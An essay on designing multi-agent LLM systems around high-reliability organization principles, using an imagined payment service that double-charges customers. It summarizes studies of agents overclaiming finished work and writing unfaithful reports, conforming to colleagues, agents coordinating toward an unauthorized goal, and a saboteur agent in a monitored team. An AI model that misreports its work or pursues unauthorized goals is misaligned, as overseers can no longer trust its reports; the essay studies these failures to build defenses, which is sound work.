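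A builder may gain more by removing a handoff than by describing it better. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) reanalyzed Cemri and colleagues' data and found that the number of handoffs was enough to account for the misalignment failures in ChatDev and Magentic-One. It couldn't test this properly in three other systems because the number of handoffs hardly varied in them.

### Whether a rule can produce attention

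Critics could object that writing mindfulness down destroys it, because a group has to keep practicing mindfulness, and a written rule turns it into a routine that an agent can complete without thinking. If the role specification requires the reviewer to list one risk for every release, the reviewer can list any risk and move on. Xian and colleagues' account is open to this objection because it treats an organization's behavior as a set of routines and their reliable execution as a sign of good performance. The payment service's agents could execute every routine reliably even on the day that customers pay twice. If the objection is right, we would also expect superficial checks like those in Cemri and colleagues' data.

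The reply is that a routine can trigger attention, as the constant talk on a carrier's voice channels did for experienced sailors.

Some evidence suggests that this works for agents too. In Yang and colleagues' tests of teams without role prompts, gemma-4 kept the same wrong answer throughout 84.5% of its failed runs when it got no feedback. When the code showed the agents the evaluator's verdict and a hint, with otherwise identical prompts, recovery rose from 5% to 61%. The evaluator could see the correct answer when it wrote its hints, so the feedback was unusually good. But the agents reconsidered because of new information, without being told to be more vigilant.

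This suggests that a routine is most useful when it gives the agent information it didn't produce itself, such as a test result or the bank's own log. A routine in which the agent only reflects on its work gives it nothing new to notice.

### Rewriting the reviewer's role

Suppose the role specification for the payment service's reviewer reads: "You are a vigilant reviewer. Be thorough and put safety first." The reviewer receives the changes to the retry delay, the storage of payment records and the alerts. It runs the tests for each change, they all pass, and it approves the release. Its actions are consistent with its instructions, but someone reading its report couldn't tell whether it was vigilant.

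A more useful version gives each principle a trigger, required evidence, a power and an output that others can inspect.

| Principle | Trigger | Required evidence | Power | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | A test fails, then passes when repeated | Logs of both runs and a cause for the difference | Hold the release until someone finds the cause or the on-call engineer accepts the risk | An entry in the failure log, even if no harm followed |
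| Reluctance to simplify | A change affects timing, stored records or alerts | One way it could combine with other recent changes to charge a customer twice, and a test of it | Run all recent changes together in the test system | The scenario and the test result |
| Sensitivity to operations | A change affects how the service charges cards | Retry and duplicate counts from the last five minutes | Read the bank's logs and the live counters directly | The readings beside their expected range |
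| Commitment to resilience | A release is ready for approval | A timed rehearsal of undoing it | Refuse a release that nobody can undo within ten minutes | The time the rehearsal took |
| Deference to expertise | The reviewer can't explain a result | An answer from the agent that last changed the relevant part, or from its notes | Question any agent without going through the orchestrator | The answer word for word, with any remaining disagreement |

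The second row now applies to all three changes. The reviewer might suggest a failure in which the bank completes a charge but the confirmation is lost. It would then run the changes together for longer than the ten-minute retry delay, see the test customer pay twice and block the release. Under the last row, an expert shares knowledge with the reviewer but doesn't make the decision.

The triggers need to be selective. Suppose the service makes 40 changes a day, six of which affect timing, records or alerts, and each combined test takes 15 minutes. Testing only those six takes an hour and a half a day. Testing all 40 would take ten hours, and the orchestrator would have a good reason to ask for the rule's removal.

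Each part of the specification should be implemented with a mechanism that suits it. Ordinary software should detect most of the triggers, because the reviewer may not realize that a change to record storage matters. Direct access to the bank's logs is granted through permissions. The deployment tool can reject an approval if any required evidence is missing. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, strict formats left many runs unfinished, so after two malformed reports the tool should keep the release blocked and alert the on-call engineer.

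Only the choice of scenario has to depend on instruction text, and the objection about routines still applies to it. Software can confirm that the reviewer wrote a scenario but can't reliably assess its quality. The reviewer might propose the same harmless scenario for every release. The tool could reject a scenario that repeats a recent one, and the engineer could read a few each week, but neither check would guarantee that the reviewer thought carefully.

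The table also has an advantage over a real specification, because its triggers come from an accident the builder already knows about. Suppose instead that the bank starts using its "pending" code to mean "failed." The payment service hasn't changed, so there is no release to review and none of the five triggers applies. The builder therefore has to revise the role regularly, starting with recent surprises that matched none of the triggers.

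Agents can help revise roles. *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to rewrite another agent's role from a summary of that agent's failures, without assuming that the original role was correct. The summary covers only failures that have already happened, so a human should approve any rewrite that removes a safety requirement.

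## Getting agents to act with regard to the whole operation

A role specification describes one agent at a time, but the double charge in the payment service came from three agents that each did their own job correctly. To prevent such accidents, agents must also take account of one another's work. Language-model agents do this poorly when they just talk things over, mainly because they don't ask what the others know. The best-tested remedy is a fixed procedure that makes every agent state relevant facts before the group decides. Shared records, read-back and announced intentions are sensible additions, but the case for them rests more on reasoning and analogy with human teams than on testing.

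### Collective mind on the flight deck

Karl Weick and Karlene Roberts described this kind of attention in *Collective Mind in Organizations* (1993), using aircraft carrier flight operations as their example. They defined collective mind as "a pattern of heedful interrelations of actions in a social system". Heedful interrelating means acting with attention to how one's own work fits into and affects the group's work.

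In their account, members contribute by doing their own part of the work. They represent the joint system by understanding that their actions connect with everyone else's. They subordinate their work to that system by fitting it to the needs of the joint action.

*Operationalizing Heedful Interrelating* (Stephens and Lyddy, 2016) retells the example of a pilot landing on a carrier. He gets instructions from the air tower, the landing signal officer's platform and people who monitor aircraft away from the ship. These sources are fairly independent, but he treats them as one, which is safe only if each speaks with the others in mind. If the tower gave a correct instruction without considering what the landing signal officer was about to say, the pilot would have to reconcile the two in the last seconds of his approach, even though everyone had done their own job properly.

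Two naval collisions show what can happen when a crew lacks such a joint picture. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a research review, reports that the crews of USS Fitzgerald and the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad had enough data on their radar and other displays but never turned it into a shared understanding they could act on. The review suggests that people on board had fewer working lines of communication than the ships' arrangements relied on.

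### The three parts in an agent

An agent contributes heedfully when its messages give the receiver what it needs. In the payment service, the agent that lengthens the retry delay would ordinarily report that the change is finished and its tests pass. The orchestrator needs to know this, but it doesn't help the agent that manages stored records. That agent needs to know that a retry can now arrive ten minutes after the first attempt, so any record that identifies a charge has to be kept for longer than that.

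Representing requires a model of what the others are doing. In his study of Mann Gulch, a 1949 wildfire that killed 13 firefighters, Weick wrote that people can "run the group in their head" and use it to guide their own actions, and even take over a role that somebody else has left. An agent's picture of its current colleagues has to come from the text it receives, so the builder must supply it and keep it up to date. One test is to ask the storage agent what the service will do if a retry arrives after the record of the charge is gone. The agent has the part of the picture that matters if it answers that the customer will pay again.

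Subordinating may mean that an agent delays its own subtask. The storage agent could finish its change now or wait an hour until the retry delay is settled. An orchestrator scored on finished requests would count the wait as a loss, so the workflow needs a "waiting on another task" status that carries no penalty. But if the retry agent is itself waiting to learn how long the records will last, neither agent will finish. A time limit would break the deadlock by having the orchestrator decide which setting to settle first when time runs out.

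Agents' heed for their joint work is only as good as the goal they share. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an August report from the AI evaluator METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that closely coordinated agents can serve an unauthorized goal.

### Whether heed needs experience and care

Weick and Roberts took the idea of heed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. For Ryle, driving carefully is a single activity in which the driver thinks about what he is doing as he does it. He described heedful action with words such as "vigilantly" and "conscientiously", which suggest that heed belongs to people who have experience and care what happens. An agent that starts each task afresh may lack both the experience and the concern that a sailor working a few feet from a jet engine is likely to have.

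A less demanding view is that an agent acts heedfully if its actions change as they should when the state of the others' work changes, and that nothing more is required. Weick and Roberts partly support this view, since they locate the collective mind in the pattern of actions. They also distinguished a group that has worked together for some time from one with a developed collective mind, so working together for a long time isn't enough to produce heed. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) holds that agent groups show organizational behavior, but that it rests on context, protocols, memory and validation instead of motivation, identity and trust.

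Stephens and Lyddy's experiment offers some evidence from human teams. They asked 50 groups of three undergraduates to compose a song together, and rated short stretches of video. Groups whose members spread their attention more between themselves and others, and responded more to one another, had a stronger feeling of the team as a whole. The more responsive groups also performed better. An observer can see responsiveness on video without knowing what anyone felt, which fits the view that the right dependence is enough. But the more responsive students may also have cared more about the task, and mistakes in it couldn't hurt anyone.

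The dispute matters in practice in situations nobody has tested. A builder can change the retry delay and check whether the storage agent changes its plan, but this tests only the dependencies somebody thought of. A person who cares about not charging customers twice will look for other dependencies. Agents might do the same, whatever we conclude about their inner lives, but experiments suggest they often don't.

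### Tests with hidden information

Social psychologists have studied the problem since the 1980s with hidden-profile tasks. A group must choose between several options, and the facts that everyone has favor a wrong one. Members can identify the right option only by pooling the facts that they hold separately, and they don't know in advance that their information differs.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) presents a benchmark of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents choose between three places to take refuge. All four know that West City lies across a bridge and has hotels with supplies, that East Town lies through a tunnel and has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows something the others don't. The first knows that the river is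 just below the bridge, the second that a dam upstream is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill. Each fact looks fairly harmless by itself, like the three changes to the payment service.

GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks. Li and colleagues kept 57 of its 200 drafts. In those 57, agents working alone were right at least 80% of the time when they had all the facts and at most 20% of the time when they had only their own. The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each task. After discussion, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts from the start. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups. Individual ability was a poor predictor of group performance,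 since versions of GPT-5 did little better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Newer models may do better, but a builder can't assume so from their scores on other tests.

People find these tasks hard too. On three of them, discussion raised human accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, just over half of the way to the 60.4% scored by people who had all the facts. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 0.8% to 23.3%, less than a third of the way to the 73.3% it scored with all the facts.

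Longer discussions didn't solve the problem. When they ran for 20 rounds instead of 15, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 23.3% to 13.3%, although a difference of that size on three tasks could be noise. Telling the agents that their information differed raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%.

Larger groups generally did worse, with groups of three agents right 51.4% of the time and groups of seven 2.3%. The decline is uncertain because the tasks differed between sizes, groups of seven had only five tasks, and groups of six did better than groups of five. But it should worry anyone who adds agents to bring more information together.

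### Making agents disclose what they know

Li and colleagues also tried to find out where the groups went wrong. On 18 tasks, they compared free discussion with three procedures.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes what the others have disclosed | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents share facts, challenge the leading option, then vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
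| Every agent discloses everything in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The last row shows that the agents could combine facts once they had them, but in free discussion they failed to share what they knew or ask what the others knew.

Agents can easily share everything when each has only eight facts, but a coding agent that has read fifty files can't usefully send them all to everyone. The procedure in the third row is more practical. In each of two rounds, every agent shares one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before it votes.

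The improvement is probably smaller than the table suggests. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17.3% in free discussion on these 18 tasks, but 55.0% across all 65. Against the higher figure, its gain from the procedure would be about 18 points instead of 55. The tasks also suit the procedure unusually well, because the private facts count against the popular option, and the procedure asks agents for reasons against that option. If the agents in the refuge example had each shared four of their eight facts at random, all four private facts would have been shared only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). In ordinary work, the missing fact may be unrelated to the option that everyone prefers.

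The procedure still takes little effort to copy. Before a joint release, each of the payment service's coding agents could say what it has changed that other agents might rely on, and name one way the release could charge a customer twice. The storage agent would report that records now last five minutes, and the retry agent would report that retries come after ten minutes.

A fixed procedure uses two rounds for every decision, including trivial ones. *Consilience* (2026) argues that the system should instead decide during the discussion when to ask for missing evidence, challenge a conclusion or stop. This could save messages, but stopping too soon would reproduce the original failure.

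### False agreement

Agents can agree on a decision before they have grounds for it. In Li and colleagues' transcripts, weaker models settled on East Town before sharing their private facts. Stronger models noted when information was new to them ("Your point about the dam is new to me") and asked for missing facts.

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, found a related habit in teams of different models. Four agents discussed a question for four rounds and then voted. They tended to average the views of better- and worse-informed members, even when the researchers told them which member knew most. On five standard benchmarks, teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member. If that member could solve 80 problems out of 100, the team would solve between about 47 and 75. Larger teams compromised more, and teams that compromised more did worse.

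Compromise is dangerous when two settings have to fit together. Suppose a payment is retried after ten minutes, and the storage agent wants to keep payment records for five minutes while the reviewer wants twelve. If they compromise on eight and a half, the record is deleted before the retry arrives, and the customer still pays twice. Agents should therefore be willing to compromise on when and in what order they do their work, but not on facts such as how long the system waits before retrying.

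A builder can have each agent record its answer before the discussion, and require any agent that changes its mind to name the fact that persuaded it. Adding a dissenter is riskier. When Li and colleagues told one agent in four to argue against the others, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 88.9% to 30.6%. Compromise also has a benefit, because Pappu and colleagues' teams lost little when one member tried to sabotage them. A builder who makes agents more stubborn should check that one bad member can't mislead them more easily as a result.

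### A shared state record

A shared state record lets agents look up what the others have changed or plan to change. For each setting, it could list the current value, the planned value, the agent responsible and the time of the last check. Software should fill in as much of it as possible from the live system, because the hidden-profile tests show that agents often don't volunteer what they know.

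Even a complete record can fail if no agent compares its entries. It might list a retry delay of ten minutes next to a storage time of five minutes without any agent noticing the conflict, much as the two ships' crews had the data but not the shared understanding. Entries can also go out of date. If the record still gives the storage time as one hour, the retry agent will conclude that a ten-minute delay is safe. Entries should therefore expire, and agents should check the live value before acting on one. A false entry is worse than a false message because every agent may read it.

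Sharing everything also gives agents too much to read. If each of six agents posts a 200-word update after each of 20 steps and reads everyone else's, each reads 20,000 words. With thirty agents, each reads 116,000 words and has to find the sentence about the retry delay among them. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* states the general condition that the gains from specialization, diversity, parallel work and checking have to exceed the burden of sharing context.

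Each agent could list the settings its work depends on, so that software can alert it when one changes. But the storage agent may not realize that its work depends on the retry delay. Sending every agent a ten-word summary of every update would partly cover such gaps. In the group of thirty, each agent would then have 5,800 words to read.

### Reading instructions back

Pilots repeat a controller's instructions aloud so the controller can catch mistakes. Agents need a similar check because they don't always follow instructions either. In Yang and Shi's customer-service teams, the database agent often deviated from what the orchestrator told it to do.

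A language model can copy an instruction without working out what it implies, so the receiver should restate the instruction and add its main consequence rather than repeat it word for word. If the orchestrator writes "Keep charge records for five," the storage agent might answer that it will delete them after five minutes, and that a later retry will then look like a new charge. An orchestrator that meant five hours can then see the misunderstanding.

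The orchestrator may approve a read-back without comparing it with the intended instruction, so ordinary software should check numbers and units against the original request. An agent can also accurately read back a bad instruction. Each read-back adds at least one message, so a builder might require it only for instructions that affect how money moves.

### Announcing irreversible steps

Before taking a step that nobody can undo, an agent can announce what it is about to do, what it expects to happen and how the organization could limit any damage. In the Mann Gulch study, Weick recalls from his work with Roberts that people who avoided accidents on aircraft carriers made sure they had a way out before getting into anything.

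Silence after the announcement of a planned step is poor evidence of consent. An agent runs only when a program calls it, so a silent agent may never have received the announcement. The software should call each agent whose work the step affects and hold the step until all of them have answered.

Agents can miss a conflict when they announce changes simultaneously. Suppose the retry agent and the storage agent announce their changes in the same minute. The retry agent compares its new ten-minute delay with the live storage time of one hour and finds no conflict. The storage agent compares its new five-minute storage time with the live retry delay of one minute and finds none either. Both changes go ahead and together make the double charge possible. The software therefore has to compare each announcement with the other pending ones, or let only one change through at a time.

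### An agent that watches the joins

None of the three coding agents is responsible for checking that the retry delay and the storage time are compatible. A builder can give that job to a separate agent that writes no code and reads the others' plans while they work. The reviewer could also catch a conflict before release, but by then the code is written and a deadline may be close.

The number of combinations limits what such an agent can examine. Forty changes a day make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. If the agent considers only the six changes that affect timing, stored records or alerts, there are 15 pairs and 20 groups of three. It needs to check the groups of three as well as the pairs, because two of the changes caused the double charge and a third hid it.

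When the agent finds a conflict, it should write down the condition that must hold, which here is that records must outlast the longest retry. Software can then check that condition on every later change, so the organization no longer depends on an agent noticing the problem again.

The other agents may describe their plans inaccurately, so the watching agent also needs to see the changes they actually make. It will still miss problems in how their work fits with systems outside the organization, such as when a bank changes the meaning of one of its codes, unless it also receives the bank's notices and a sample of its live replies.

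## Countering trained habits that make agents explain anomalies away

An agent that has all the relevant evidence can still settle on the first explanation that lets work continue. Reluctance to simplify guards against this by keeping several explanations open until evidence rules some of them out. But training language models as assistants tends to reward agreement, confidence and finished work. Builders can counter this by keeping a log of unexplained observations, where an entry is closed only when there is evidence to explain it, and by having a second agent investigate serious anomalies without seeing the first diagnosis. These measures do more than telling agents to be more skeptical, which is a weak remedy.

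Suppose the payment service has a test that withholds the bank's confirmation, so that the service retries the charge, and then checks that the customer paid only once. The test fails once in 40 runs. The failed run's log ends with a timeout message, and further up it contains two charge requests for the same order, four milliseconds apart. A coding agent reruns the test, sees it pass, and labels it "flaky," programmers' term for a test that sometimes fails without any change to the code, often for harmless reasons.

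The agent learned almost nothing from the second run. If a real fault appears in 2.5% of runs, one rerun will miss it 97.5% of the time. The agent would need 119 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the failure again.

### Agreement with users and colleagues

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a person's stated view even when it is wrong. Researchers attribute it partly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models toward answers that people rate highly. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reviews experiments in which models often adopted a user's wrong suggestion after the user pushed back, then compounded the error in later turns. In medical tests summarized in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026), models accepted false information from insistent users up to 100% of the time. If an on-call engineer asks an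 agent, "That's just the flaky test again, right?", the agent may therefore agree even if the failure has a different cause.

Other agents can have the same effect. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, had three models follow a chain of three facts through a noisy system log to find a reference number. Every prompt also offered a wrong number as an unverified guess, which by itself the models adopted in at most 2% of runs. When the researchers told the models that two named auditors had agreed on the wrong number, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 23% on tasks with background text from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy never fell below 83% on those tasks, but it dropped to 59% on two other sets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected.

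GPT-5.4's written reasoning still included many of the facts that led to the right number, so in some runs the model apparently had the answer but didn't give it. The auditors existed only as names in the prompt, and a live discussion might go differently. But an agent also receives its real colleagues' views as text, so a note that the coding agent and the orchestrator both consider the test flaky would reach the reviewer in much the same form as the auditors' views did.

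### Reward for a confident answer

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know," so a model that is 30% sure of an answer scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers who optimize models for such tests teach them to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviewed used this scoring. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people whose ratings guide training often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. These arguments about incentives don't measure how much of a model's overconfidence comes from its training.

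The overconfidence itself is easier to measure. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once with a key detail missing, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer only about a third of the time. When they answered the incomplete questions, 52.0% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the full questions.

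Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think." A reader comparing a right answer with a wrong one by hedging alone would pick out the wrong one 56% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so agents that reason longer may do better. Still, an engineer who reads "flaky" in a report shouldn't assume from the wording that the agent found a cause.

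### Preference for a finished task

An open anomaly keeps an agent from finishing, and agents often present unfinished work as complete. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five file-review tasks, one of which was to decide whether a payments service was ready for release. All the files fit within each model's context window. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, because the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. That share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

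The files also contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. This was mainly because they skipped reading, since agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%), but their readers knew to look further.

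Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, so it may be less common in ordinary work. They suggest that training rewards the appearance of completion, but they didn't test this. They measured unread files rather than wrong diagnoses, but an agent that skips files might also skip the part of a log that shows two charges. Getting agents to report their shortcuts honestly takes further measures.

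### Summaries that drop the odd detail

An observation can also disappear when one agent summarizes for another. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of records of developers working with coding agents, describes a case in which a program played no sound. An agent assigned to investigate suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. In the final report, this became a definite claim that the component "doesn't carry audio data," although nobody had isolated it as the cause.

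In another case, a command filtered a code checker's output to show only lines containing "Checked". After reading that the tool had checked 236 files, the agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. The filter had removed the other lines before the model saw the output, so an instruction to be careful would not have helped.

These cases don't show how often summaries lose important details, but in a random sample of 435 work reports, 37.2% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of 339 such claims, which agents had admitted after users challenged them, 25 presented a cause or mechanism as established without enough evidence. The "flaky" label would belong in that group. If the orchestrator then shortens "39 of 40 passed, one flaky failure" to "tests pass," the reviewer won't know that a test failed.

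### What has improved in newer models

Guessing has declined in at least some newer models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* claims that GPT-5 produces significantly fewer confident falsehoods, especially when it reasons first. MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI’s New Research Blames Industry Benchmarks for AI Hallucinations* reports OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA, a factual test. The older o4-mini answered 75% of questions wrongly, compared with 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The newer model also got slightly fewer right (22% against 24%), but it declined to answer 52% of the questions, while the older one declined 1%.

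False claims of completion have proved harder to remove. OpenAI tried to correct them in its o3 model by rewarding the model for admitting failure on impossible tasks. Yet in Smyth and colleagues' tests, the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports on 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews.

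Shehata and Li's results show that at least one recent model resists going along when its colleagues agree. The results don't show a trend, because the models tested came from different developers. A builder can run a small version of the experiment on the model the organization will use, and repeat it after each upgrade.

### Advantages agents have over people

In some ways, agents should find it easier than people to keep an open mind. A model can list ten explanations in seconds, and it has no reputation to protect when it withdraws one. A builder can also tell it to disagree, and it doesn't face the risk that a junior employee takes in contradicting a manager. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, says that prompting an agent to take a contrarian view can help counter sycophancy.

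The evidence for such prompts is mixed. In an experiment described in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), encouraging debating agents to prefer correctness over agreement didn't appear to reduce how often they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. In Li and colleagues' tests with hidden information, a designated dissenter helped GPT-4.1 but badly hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash. Listing many explanations also helps little if the agent still acts on the first one.

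A more dependable advantage over human teams is that a builder can start a new agent that has never seen the first diagnosis, while people can't easily forget what their senior engineer has told them.

### A second agent that hasn't seen the diagnosis

In the payment service, software could send the full log of any failed charging test to a second agent but leave out the word "flaky." *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) supports this approach. It finds that agents do better correcting their own work alone than in unguided debate with copies of the same model, and identifies conformity as one of three ways that peers' messages damage reasoning.

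Shehata and Li's experiment suggests that hiding who believes a diagnosis might be enough, because the wrong number did little harm until auditors endorsed it. The second agent could then receive "slow test machine" as one item in an unsigned list, which would save it some work. But a made-up reference number is much simpler than a diagnosis, so it is safer to hide both the diagnosis and who believes it. The software also has to remove the diagnosis from the test's name, code comments and the shared state record, because it can leak through any of them.

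Isolation doubles the work, so a builder might reserve it for anomalies that could affect how money moves. It also prevents an agent from learning from a colleague who is right, a benefit of agreement that *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) raises. The two agents should therefore compare evidence once both have finished, without compromising between a right and a wrong diagnosis. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since two copies of one model can make the same mistake.

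### Rival explanations that predict different things

An agent can easily satisfy a rule that requires three explanations by adding two implausible ones to the one it favors. The rule is more useful if the agent must also state what each explanation predicts and how to check it. For the failed test, the second agent might produce this list.

| Explanation | What the log should show | What should change the failure rate |
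|---|---|---|
| The test machine was slow | One charge request and a late reply | A longer time limit |
| An earlier test left data behind | A record that this test didn't create | Running the test by itself |
| Two processes handled the same retry | Two charge requests close together | A delay between checking for an earlier charge and recording the new one |

The log is already evidence against the first explanation. The third describes a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first. Before charging a card, each process checks whether the service has already charged that order. If both check before either has recorded its charge, both find no earlier charge, and the customer pays twice.

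To test the third explanation, the second agent adds a half-second delay between the check and the record. The test now fails in 38 of 40 runs, as that explanation predicts. A slow machine or leftover data wouldn't explain why a delay at that exact point matters so much.

The fault is also worth fixing. If the service handles 1,200 charges an hour and retries 1% of them, a 2.5% failure rate means about seven duplicate charges a day. But one failure in 40 runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.06% to 13%, so the actual number could be anywhere from one duplicate every five or six days to nearly forty a day.

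### A record that only evidence can close

The role specification in the earlier example already requires the reviewer to log any test that fails and then passes. A record of unexplained observations would also keep each entry open until someone explains it. An entry should contain the exact output, what the agent expected, the possible explanations, and the evidence for and against each one. It should also link to the complete log, in case the agent copied the wrong lines. An agent can list "flaky" as a possible explanation but can't close the entry on that basis.

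To close an entry, an agent must attach a result that would probably have been different if its explanation were wrong. Suppose the second agent repairs the race condition by letting only one process at a time check and record a charge. Passing the original test 40 times in a row would be weak evidence that the repair worked, because the unrepaired code would do the same about 36% of the time (0.975⁴⁰ ≈ 0.36). Passing 40 times with the half-second delay still in place would be strong evidence, because the unrepaired code failed almost every time under those conditions.

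Ordinary software can check that the result exists, but judging whether it supports the explanation takes a person or another agent. Yang, He and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares each claim in a report with the record of the agent's work, guided by a list of common errors. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. When the same model was only asked to find unfaithful claims, those figures were 59.7% and 78.8%. A checker therefore benefits from specific guidance, but even the guided detector missed about one unfaithful claim in eight.

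Some anomalies will take too much work to explain. The on-call engineer can accept the risk and set a date to look again, but the entry should stay open. If another test fails in the same part of the code, the two entries together may reveal a fault that neither showed alone. The builder shouldn't score agents on how few entries remain open, since that would reward them for closing entries too early, which the record is meant to prevent.

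### Scoring that credits doubt

Kalai and colleagues propose telling a model how much a wrong answer will cost. The instructions set a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. (For *t* = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

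A builder might set *t* at 0.9 for the record of unexplained observations, so that an agent loses nine points for wrongly closing an entry. An agent that is 80% sure the test is harmless would then expect to lose a point by closing the entry (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should leave the entry open. With no penalty, it would expect to gain 0.8 points by closing it.

The scoring rule can change which model looks better. On SimpleQA, o4-mini is more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, 24% to 22%. If each wrong answer loses a point, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher, with −4 to o4-mini's −51.

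The failed attempt to make debating agents prefer correctness suggests that stating a penalty in the prompt may not change an agent's behavior. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the argument, calls a test with stated penalties an "open rubric." It suggests using such tests to see whether a model changes how often it declines to answer when the stated penalties change. A builder could use these tests to choose between models, and could plant faults so that the true cause of some anomalies is known.

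### When agents raise too many doubts

Constant suspicion also does damage. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) studied teams of four gpt-5.4-mini agents making soup in a simulated kitchen. In some teams, one agent secretly disrupted the work. The researchers told some teams to point out bottlenecks and others to also identify who was causing them.

Stronger monitoring raised output from 2.7 soups to 4.8 in teams with the saboteur that was hardest to diagnose, an agent that left ingredients in inconvenient places. But when nobody was misbehaving, it cut output from 8.0 soups to 5.0, because agents treated ordinary delays as a teammate's failure and interrupted one another to say so. On these figures, stronger monitoring increases average output only if that saboteur is present more than 59% of the time. A missed fault can do far more harm in a payment service, so stronger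 monitoring would be worthwhile there even if faults were much rarer, though the interruptions would still take time.

Humans who receive too many warnings may stop reading them. Suppose the payment service makes 40 changes a day and runs 500 tests on each, and every test fails for harmless reasons once in 1,000 runs. That produces 20 harmless failures a day, or 100 in a working week. About 39% of changes would have at least one (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰), so holding every release that had an unexplained failure would stop much of the work. If one real fault a week is hidden among the harmless failures, an engineer who spends five minutes on each report would need more than eight hours to check them all.

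A screening agent that forwards 90% of real faults and 10% of harmless failures would leave the engineer about 11 reports a week, but it would miss one real fault in ten. Entries it doesn't forward stay open in the record and can reach her if the failure recurs, which makes that loss easier to accept. Agents can therefore write down every doubt while interrupting a human for only a few. The builder might limit interruptions and holds on releases to failures that could affect how money moves and repeated failures that nobody has explained.

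The content of a warning matters too. Heo and colleagues found that teams recovered better when one message both named the source of a problem and described what was wrong. Teams facing the hardest saboteur named it in 97% of episodes but included a diagnosis in only 31%, and often repeated the same order. An on-call engineer has little reason to stop what she is doing if she reads "Possible issue in retry test," but she knows what to check and how soon if she reads "Two charge requests for one order, four milliseconds apart, in the release due at 6 p.m."

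## Moving decisions to the best-informed agent during an anomaly

Even after a clear warning, the agent in charge of deciding what to do may understand the problem less well than the agent that found it. A builder can let every agent stop a dangerous operation, then have software assign one limited decision to the agent with the best evidence and revoke that authority afterward. Discussion among the agents is a poor substitute, because language models tend to compromise with an expert instead of following it. But reassigning the decision helps only if the organization can usually identify the expert.

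### Rank and knowledge on a carrier

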